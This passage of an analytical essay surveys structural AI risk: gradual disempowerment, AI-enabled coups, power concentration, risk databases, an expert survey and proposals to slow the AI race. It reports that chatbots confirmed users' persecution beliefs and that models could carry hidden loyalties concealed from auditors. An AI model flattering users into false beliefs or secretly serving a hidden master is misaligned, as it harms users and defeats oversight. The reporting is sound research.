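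He makes a strong case that the most powerful people would be hard to disempower, but he considers it a real risk that states will neglect citizens whose labour they do not need. Power could become concentrated in this way without anyone deliberately seizing it.

### Resistance and permanence

Jedlička criticizes gradual scenarios for technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society merely adapts. In his reading, Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback loops that make matters worse, give little attention to collective action, and treat people as onlookers. The 2025 paper assumes that security forces equipped with AI would contain any revolt.

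Workers have often resisted technology that threatened their jobs. English textile workers attacked machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to demand limits on AI. Jedlička notes that AI now threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects countries to diverge. Labour protections could soften the shock in the European Union, while China's government can control both the technology and what the public hears about it.

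He calls his alternative a "social singularity", a point at which people's expectations of advanced AI change society enough to redirect the technology. For example, voters who fear mass unemployment might restrict AI before it causes any.

This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth decline that happens everywhere at once, but it does less to show that resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and the screenwriters could put pressure on the studios because the studios still needed their scripts. In the strike example, workers can cost the state 20 units while labour supplies most of its revenue, but only 2.5 later. They have the most leverage at the start, when they have the least evidence of harm. Jedlička does not estimate how strong each form of resistance would be, and accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment.

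Davidson suggests that researchers leave most of the problem until later, because a gradual process would give people time to understand it and better AI to help them respond, whereas a sudden AI takeover might give no second chance. This is reasonable if people remain able to respond. But if that ability shrinks while the evidence accumulates, the best time to act may come before the problem is obvious.

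Permanence is the least certain part of the argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to restore it. A country that relies on AI to run its power grid does not meet the first condition if its citizens can still change the rules. A country under a harsh military occupation might meet the first condition but not the second, since occupations end. For both conditions to hold, AI would have to remove the usual routes to recovery, such as elections, strikes, revolts and outside help. Kulveit and colleagues explain how AI could weaken each of these, but not how likely it is to remove all of them for good.

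### Measurements from chatbot conversations

The largest attempt to measure disempowerment, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), concerns individual users. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They defined a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's deeper values, they mainly measured the potential for these harms. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of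 a human's.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted view of reality | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
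| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others it wrote complete messages for users to send to their partners, and some users sent them and regretted it. The rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort users' view of reality. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because many users who regret following advice never return to say so.

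Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common, especially from about June 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause. Possible explanations include new models, a change in who leaves ratings, and users' greater willingness to discuss personal problems.

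Users approved of potentially harmful conversations more often than average. They also approved more often when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, but less often when they had acted against their values. In a separate experiment with 360 invented prompts, the researchers selected the answers scored highest by a preference model, which predicts what answers people will like and helps to train chatbots. This did not much change how often answers were disempowering.

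These ratings are the part of the study most relevant to the wider argument, because they weaken the assumption that people will demand AI that challenges them and give some support to Davidson's scenario in which customers prefer flattering AI. The rest of the study has little bearing on institutions. Its data would not include an accountant who loses her job to AI, and a man who has Claude write his love letters is no less useful to his employer or the state.

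Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and describe the 2025 scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what they measured. They suggest one possible link. If teams of people and AI outperform people working alone, but the people in those teams defer to AI on questions of value, important work could increasingly reflect values that nobody holds. They did not test this, which would require data on organisations, such as who makes their decisions and whether anyone can overrule the AI. Economic data are more relevant to the 2025 argument, but the studies in the latest International AI Safety Report had found no effect on overall employment.

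### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues wrote that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. Their own suggestions fall into four groups:

- measuring how much of the economy, culture and government AI runs;
- limiting AI's influence, for instance by requiring human decisions in important matters or taxing AI revenue;
- strengthening people's influence, for instance through faster democratic procedures and AI that represents individual citizens;
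- studying how to keep a whole society, and not only its AI systems, responsive to people.

None of these is a test that a developer could run on one model. An AI accountant might get the same test results whether it prepared 1% of a country's tax returns or all of them, but the country would depend on it far more in the second case. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists gradual loss of control among six catastrophic risks. The capability tests that leading AI companies usually run cover three of the others: cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

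Taxing AI is the most developed proposal, but it does not directly address the mechanism of disempowerment. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends taxing the tokens that models process, and argues that governments should act before they lose the incentive. The tax could pay for benefits when wages fall, but it would also make the state depend more on AI and less on workers, the change that weakened the strike in the earlier example. To protect people's influence as well as their incomes, a government would have to make the payments hard for its successors to cancel, perhaps by writing them into the constitution.

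One proposal does apply to individual AI systems. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines a person's power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and proposes that an AI system increase that power and share it fairly between people and over time. Testers could check whether a particular system does this. However, the proposal does not yet cover people's power over one another's ability to reach their goals, which is a large part of politics. For example, someone with an excellent AI doctor, lawyer and tutor could achieve much more in her own life, even if going on strike would put almost no pressure on the government.

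## Power concentration, between structure and misuse

Davidson doubts that humanity as a whole would gradually lose power to aligned AI, but he thinks a few people could use such AI to take power from everyone else. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argued that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. A coup has a leader who could choose not to attempt it, unlike the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which nobody has to plan.

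### Why coups have needed many people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss a prosecutor who was investigating President Richard Nixon. A third official then carried out the order. Refusal does not always stop a leader, but it can delay the leader's plans and alert the public.

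Suppose a general needs ten unit commanders to join a coup, and each independently has an 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is only 11% (0.8¹⁰). If obedient AI systems replace eight of them, it rises to 64% (0.8²). Real commanders watch one another, so *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes coups as coordination games. A general may win over all ten commanders by making victory look inevitable, but he would not need to persuade anyone if he had enough obedient AI systems.

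AI could also help a coup leader stay in power by making strikes ineffective and eventually allowing the leader to replace even the people who supported the coup.

The argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Davidson and colleagues estimated that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion such systems. The range is wide mainly because estimates of the human brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000.

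### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors. The first is AI that is openly loyal to the leader of an institution. In one of their scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival country. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority, so some robots would obey an illegal order. The rush to keep up with the rival is enough to create an opportunity for a coup, even if nobody is planning one when the army buys the robots.

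The second is hidden loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. The head of an AI company could order its AI researchers to build this loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to later generations, including some that the army buys. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims, though in 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered such deception basic and easy to discover. In one experiment they cite, teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, but a team that could only question the model did not. Outside auditors may therefore miss a hidden loyalty if the company restricts what they can see.

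The third is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Researchers at AI companies now use the newest models in their work, but if AI takes over the research, executives could limit access to themselves. A company's lead over its rivals could also grow. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would bring as much progress in the four months after AI research becomes fully automatic as was made in the previous three years. In that case, a four-month lead would be like the gap between GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and ChatGPT.

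Someone with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to design weapons or to hack into the army's robots. They might not need to control most of the armed forces, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the fight. Exclusive access also makes hidden loyalties easier to create, since nobody else would have AI good enough to find them.

### Forethought's estimates

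Hadshar works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI. In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter published *Paths to extreme power concentration*, which gives probabilities for different routes to such concentration. The post is also on LessWrong, where the author is named only as "nonplus". Nonplus (2026) put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

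Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. In the two largest, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of a company add up to only about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and stop it.

These figures are one author's judgements, made by combining gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. The author described the ranges as wide. Breaking a forecast into steps makes the reasoning easier to criticise, but small disagreements about each step can add up to a large disagreement about the overall probability. For a hypothetical route with four steps, the overall probability is about 6% if each step has a 50% chance and about 24% if each has a 70% chance.

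The 23% figure is also conditional on both assumptions being true. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of that would put the overall risk from these routes at about 9% (0.4 × 23%), plus any risk of power concentration if either assumption is false. The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing routes than for deciding how worried to be. They also suggest that safeguards aimed only at AI companies would leave most of the risk in place.

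### Whether a company could overpower a state

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra is more worried about companies. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) observes that the leading AI companies have been within a few months of one another. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the company slightly ahead could soon have systems so far beyond everyone else's that only its own AI could defend against them. Police forces and armies would then depend on that company. Or the company might keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

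The company Cotra describes gains power because the state depends on its technology, and it need not be larger than the state's economy. Davidson and colleagues mention an economic route in a footnote but leave it out of their analysis. In that scenario, a company with a monopoly on advanced AI grows faster than the rest of the country until it can buy control of most resources, perhaps without breaking any law.

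Growth of this kind would have to be extraordinarily fast. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no company currently earns even 1% of world GDP. If one reached 1% and then grew by 50% a year while the rest of the economy grew by 3%, it would account for half of world output in a little over 12 years. At 10% a year, it would take about 70 years, giving governments far more time to tax it or break it up.

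A reader of Cotra's essay thought it much more likely that governments would partly or fully nationalise AI companies. That fits the higher probability nonplus gives to routes involving heads of government. Whether a government can restrain a company probably depends on whether it sends in the police while they can still work without the company's AI. It may have lost that option by the time Cotra's scenario is far advanced.

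### Who could be removed

A coup looks like clear misuse, because someone deliberately uses AI to take power illegitimately. It also passes the 2019 test for structural risk if many people are equally able to attempt one, because stopping any one of them would barely lower the risk, as with the skiers on the avalanche slope. It doesn't pass if only one person could stage a coup, because stopping that person would remove the risk.

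Exclusive access to AI reduces the number of people who could plot to seize power, so at any given moment the danger looks more like misuse. But removing an ambitious president gives little lasting protection if the next one inherits the same obedient army. An attempt to seize power is therefore misuse, made feasible by structural conditions that persist when the officeholder changes.

Davidson and colleagues offer another reason to pay attention to conditions. They think many leaders would be opportunists, who might consider seizing power only if they found they could do it easily. In the scenarios they find most plausible, the person wants much less power at first. A search for would-be dictators could miss such people, because they would not yet have formed a plan.

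### Concentration without a plotter

Power could also become concentrated because large companies have lower costs per customer. Frontier AI has some features of a natural monopoly, since developing a model is very expensive but serving one more customer is cheap. Suppose developing a model costs a company $10 billion a year, there are a billion customers, and serving each costs $20. Five equal companies would each have 200 million customers and spend an average of $70 per customer. One company serving everybody would spend $30. Customers who choose the cheaper product would help create the monopoly, and replacing the company's chief executive would not change those costs.

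This is a much clearer structural risk than a coup, but it is not inevitable. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge some evidence against it. In one dataset of the most expensive models, four groups appear between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty after that. The cost of training at the frontier was rising about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute needed to match an existing level of performance was falling threefold. Companies slightly behind the frontier could therefore still compete.

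But competition between AI companies would not necessarily protect workers. Labour receives about 55% of GDP, according to the LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration*, and if AI replaces workers, some of that income will go to the owners of capital whichever company wins. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the writer and lawyer Matthew Butterick likewise argues that AI could gradually corrode democracy by concentrating capital, even if it doesn't malfunction and nobody uses it maliciously.

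*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how this might change leaders' incentives. It applies the comparison with oil states to companies as well as governments, since neither would profit from educating people or keeping them healthy once AI did all the work. No leader has to be cruel for this to happen, and a successor would face the same incentives.

But incentives only partly determine what leaders do. A ruler who no longer needs the population is free to neglect it or to treat it generously. A structural process could therefore make the character of a few individuals matter more than it does now, because few other people could restrain them.

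Some cases fall between structural risk and misuse. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a future in which elections continue and voters choose whichever candidate offers them the most material benefits, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Each oligarch deliberately seeks influence but may never commit an identifiable act of usurpation that a court or an army could oppose.

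### Safeguards in models and institutions

The remedies for coups return largely to the model and the laboratory. In their summary, Davidson and colleagues make six recommendations to AI developers and four to governments, and one of the four is to require developers to carry out the other six. Developers should:

- write rules against helping with coups into the documents that describe how their models should behave;
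- have independent groups test whether the models follow those rules;
- audit models for hidden loyalties;
- keep even senior executives from secretly altering a model or using a version without safeguards;
- disclose what their models can do and how the company uses its computing power;
- share powerful capabilities with several independent groups.

Anthropic adopted a rule of the first kind in January 2026, in the new constitution for its Claude models. The constitution tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. It compares Claude to one of the "many hands" that such attempts have traditionally needed, and Claude's refusal to that of a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things Claude must never do. In less flagrant cases, Claude should consider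 whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains accountable to courts, voters or the press, and is acting openly.

The constitution is meant to restore the refusals that automation would remove, but copies of one model would not decide independently, as ten commanders would. If an argument or a secret change to the training leads one copy to obey, it will probably lead them all to obey. In the earlier example, ten copies that always make the same choice, with an 80% chance of obeying, would give the general an 80% chance of success instead of 11%. Good training could make that chance almost zero, but the public would then depend on one company's training. The constitution also covers only general-use Claude models, so Anthropic could train a specialised model under different rules.

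Cotra would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it. Both rules would need an outside body to check compliance. The second rule would prevent exclusive access, but it would also let criminals buy a model with powerful hacking abilities as soon as the company's own staff had it. Davidson and colleagues would share such abilities first with defenders of critical systems, and have several government bodies supervise military capabilities.

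Obedience to the law is also a limited safeguard, since a leader may be able to change the law or persuade judges to reinterpret it. Davidson and colleagues point out that inserting a hidden loyalty might not be illegal, and they want separate rules against it. Existing laws on frontier models do little about these risks. For example, California's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover a bloodless coup that damaged no property.

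Other safeguards change the institutions around the model. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies buy from several suppliers. If two suppliers each had an independent 5% chance of selling systems with a hidden loyalty, the chance that both did would be 0.25%. But this protection disappears if both build on the same company's model. Governments should also be wary of merging AI development into one national project, even though a merger could reduce racing and improve security.

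*The Intelligence Curse* recommends changes that extend further beyond the laboratory. It calls for developers to favour AI that assists people over AI that replaces them, and for institutions to become more democratic as AI grows more powerful. These proposals address the loss of leverage directly, but they are harder to enforce than an audit because companies would have to give up profitable automation.

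### Speculation, existing checks and incumbents

Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that all their risk factors required AI far more advanced than what existed then. Progress since then has weakened this objection, but unevenly. Cotra notes that AI can now find a huge range of flaws in important software, which makes the hacking route more credible. Robot armies are still much further off. Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that seizing military power is much harder than many people suggest. The essay is about AI that escapes human control, but a human plotter would face many of the same practical obstacles.

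Established democracies also rarely have coups. The LessWrong post attributes this to their legitimacy, the number of officials who can block a decision, and professional norms in the army and civil service. All three depend on people, so they should weaken as AI replaces the people in the relevant jobs. Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, reports that Hadshar sees centuries of thinking about checks and balances to draw on and favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI. A legislature with such access could examine a president's plans as quickly as the president's own systems produced them.

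Safeguards might also entrench whoever is already in power. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* imagined leaders who respond to the danger by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies, or by racing harder against China. The commenter did not endorse this view, but a politician who fears that an opponent will misuse AI does have a reason to control it first. Davidson and colleagues hope that leaders who don't know who will hold power next will prefer rules that bind everyone. They recommend sharing information about AI projects with legislators from all major parties, which would make it harder for a government to use its oversight of AI companies to take control of them.

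## How much attention structural risk lost and regained

Papers on gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups brought structural questions back into discussions of catastrophe, but a few prominent papers cannot show what happened across the field. Broader evidence comes from published lists of AI risks, a large survey of experts, companies' safety plans and proposals for new laws. The surveyed experts rank competition between developers among the most serious dangers from AI, yet most of the lists leave it out.

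### Published lists of risks

The AI Risk Repository is a database of risks taken from published classifications. Its first version, in 2024, covered 43 documents. For the March 2026 version, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorted them into seven domains and 24 narrower topics (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2026).

At the level of domains, structural risk does not look neglected. About 77% of the documents include a socioeconomic or environmental risk, compared with 73% for misuse and 78% for failures of AI systems. But the socioeconomic domain also contains copyright disputes and the energy use of data centres. Three of its topics are closer to structural risk:

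- power centralization, which 41% of the documents cover;
- governance failure, meaning regulation that cannot keep up with AI (27%);
- competitive dynamics, meaning races that lead to unsafe releases (21%).

A single topic within misuse is a fairer comparison for these narrow topics than misuse as a whole, which 73% of the documents cover. Cyberattacks and weapons, one such topic, appear in 60% of the documents, and competition appears in only about a third as many. However, only 26% cover dangerous capabilities, the main concern of frontier regulation, so low coverage of a topic does not prove that interest in frontier models pushed it aside.

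Slattery and colleagues also mark which topics each document covers. The table sorts by date the 72 documents with risks they could classify.

| Topic | Up to 2022 (16 documents) | 2023 (25 documents) | 2024–2025 (31 documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 9 (56%) | 10 (40%) | 24 (77%) |
| Power centralization | 8 (50%) | 9 (36%) | 12 (39%) |
| Governance failure | 7 (44%) | 7 (28%) | 6 (19%) |
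| Competitive dynamics | 3 (19%) | 4 (16%) | 7 (23%) |

For some topics these counts add up to one document fewer than the published percentages imply, which makes little difference to the pattern. In 2023 the shares of all four topics fell, including weapons, so that year's dip is poor evidence of displacement. The later change gives the displacement reading some support, because the share of documents covering weapons almost doubled while governance failure kept falling and power centralization barely recovered. Competitive dynamics rose slightly above its earlier share, though only seven of the 31 newest documents cover it. Overall, attention to structural risk recovered only weakly, if at all.

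The numbers are small, though, and the sampling changed. Most documents from before 2024 came from the original search, while 23 of the 31 newest entered the database later, mainly because experts recommended them.

The method also misses structural ideas that appear under other names. Slattery and colleagues put each risk under a single topic and followed the source's wording, so a warning that racing causes accidents might count only as a warning about accidents. They did not mark the 2025 International AI Safety Report as covering competition, although it discusses competitive pressure as one difficulty in managing risk.

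They also left out commentaries and most work on a single kind of risk. Neither Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 article nor *Gradual Disempowerment* is among the 74 documents, and studies of nuclear stability would not have qualified. The database therefore reflects what people put on general lists of AI risks, but it is a poor guide to how much research they do on each one.

### The 2025 expert survey

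*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the same 24 topics. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, and once assuming that both made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce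 the risks. All the experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most.

The table gives the results for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with practical efforts | Experts naming it a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Outside the top five |
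| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% | Outside the top five |

Two of the five are structural, and the margins of error overlap so much that the order means little. Governance failure was only slightly lower, with a 14% to 17% chance of catastrophe under business as usual.

Power centralization was also the second most common top concern. It was chosen by 23.5% of the experts, nearly twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if every expert had picked three at random. The loss of a shared sense of reality, the topic closest to epistemic security, was chosen by 21.6%, though only 16% of the documents in the Repository cover it.

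Competition ranked lower on this question than on severity. One possible reason is that only people who claimed relevant knowledge rated its severity, while everyone chose top concerns. Another is that competition causes harm by increasing other risks, so an expert who fears that a rushed model will help terrorists might reasonably choose weapons instead.

The effect of practical efforts is harder to interpret. They cut the estimated chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half, but the chance from power centralization by only about two-fifths. This difference may not mean that races are easier to fix, because the second scenario assumes that organisations and governments all make an effort. The experts were therefore estimating the danger after much of the collective action problem had been solved. Saeri and colleagues caution that a large reduction does not necessarily mean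 the experts considered a risk tractable.

These probabilities may well be too high. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher odds of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. The comparison between risks is more useful than the absolute figures, but it is probably biased towards sudden harms. Deaths from an attack are easier to rate on a five-point scale than gradual social change, and a five-year limit leaves out most of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

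The survey is good evidence that structural risks worried many experts in late 2025, but without an earlier survey with the same questions, it cannot show whether they worried less in 2023. It is also not fully independent of the Repository, since the two projects share several authors and a list of topics.

Most of the experts held developers of general-purpose AI and governments primarily responsible for addressing the risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that both could fail together, because companies under competitive pressure have reason to lobby for weaker rules. They also argue that safeguards in models cannot resolve dangers that come from market structure, and that competition policy and labour protections suit these better. Part of this argument draws on *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the idea has reached at least one broad study of AI risk.

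### What companies take on

Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* names four areas of risk but concentrates on misuse and misalignment, leaving structural risks out of scope. It also excludes mistakes, in which an AI system causes harm without knowing it, because the researchers thought ordinary testing and engineering could handle most of them.

The researchers called technical work only half of the picture and wanted developers to agree on common standards, so that competition would not cause a race to the bottom on safety. They also argued that their work could indirectly help with structural risks. For example, if developers learn to train models to follow loosely worded aims, regulators could set such aims in law.

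That argument is sound, but it depends on regulators choosing to use the tool. The same techniques would also make models more useful to companies that want to replace their staff. The team that wrote the paper and made the decision included Dafoe, a founder of the structural perspective. The decision is a clear example of dividing up work without naming anyone to do the second half.

Companies' safety frameworks, which commit them to tests and safeguards, follow a similar logic. Google DeepMind's researchers describe their framework as a way to find out whether a model could cause severe harm and, if so, to restrict access to it and protect it from theft. OpenAI's 2025 framework also starts from what a model can do. A company could follow either framework and still pressure its rivals to move faster.

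There are partial exceptions. Google DeepMind tests for harmful manipulation, and Anthropic instructs Claude in its constitution not to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Both measures address only the part of a structural problem that one company can control by changing its model.

Competition can also weaken voluntary commitments, even though they are meant to withstand it. As an example of self-regulation that may fail, Saeri and colleagues cite a 2026 report in Time that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge.

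### Proposals to slow the race

Competition between developers is a useful test of whether policy has changed, because the 2019 article treated it as a central structural problem and frontier laws address it only indirectly. In 2026, people in the industry began to ask governments to restrain this competition.

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successors. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

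Amodei, who opposes a general pause, set out possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Most of this is model-centric regulation of the kind Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023, but the waiting period is aimed more directly at the race. Suppose one company is four months ahead of its closest rival. If it alone waits for 90 days, its lead shrinks to about one month, so it has a strong reason not to wait. If the rival must also wait when it reaches the same stage, the lead stays at about four months. A rule about individual models can therefore weaken a structural cause, as long as it binds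 all the serious competitors. A company in a country without the rule would still gain three months, which is why the employees' request for an international effort matters.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase means that an industry has shaped regulation to its own advantage. This worry is reasonable when the heads of leading companies support new rules, because established companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than newcomers. Rules that slowed the race might concentrate power in the companies already ahead.

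The objection is stronger against the testing requirements than against the waiting period, which would hold back the most advanced developers the most. Saeri and colleagues worry about the opposite influence, companies pressing for weaker rules. Either kind of influence is a reason to have independent officials write the rules, but neither shows that developers could slow down without rules.

These proposals are the best evidence that concern about racing has returned to policy debates. But they are only proposals, and cover a small part of structural risk. For example, none of Amodei's measures would help workers who lose their jobs to AI or make a country's missile launchers harder to find.

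### Institutional reform and resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect the pace of its effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on those improvements. They therefore recommend reforming institutions and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

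This extends Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 argument that most defences against misuse should be outside the model. It is also close to Dafoe's early emphasis on institutions, but the three authors present it as a response to AI's wider effects rather than as a revival of structural risk, so a search for that older term would miss it.

The forecast by Kapoor and colleagues is open to challenge. If AI soon does most AI research, its abilities could improve faster than courts, schools or ministries can adapt, and their slowness would become dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues take automated research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. Institutional reform is useful in either case, though a sudden acceleration would leave much less time for it.

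In May 2024 the British government announced up to £8.5 million (about $11 million) in grants for research on "systemic AI safety", by which it meant protecting the society around AI systems. At least one government therefore saw the gap in research on structural risk during the years of greatest interest in frontier models. But the sum was slightly less than GovAI alone spent in 2025, and small for a subject that includes banks, hospitals, elections and power grids.

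Resilience and structural risk overlap only in part. A hospital with good backups suffers less from a cyberattack, whether the attacker used a carefully tested model or a rushed one. But the backups don't slow the race between developers, because the developer of the rushed model still gains by releasing it early. Institutional reform can do more, but only if it changes what companies and governments stand to gain.
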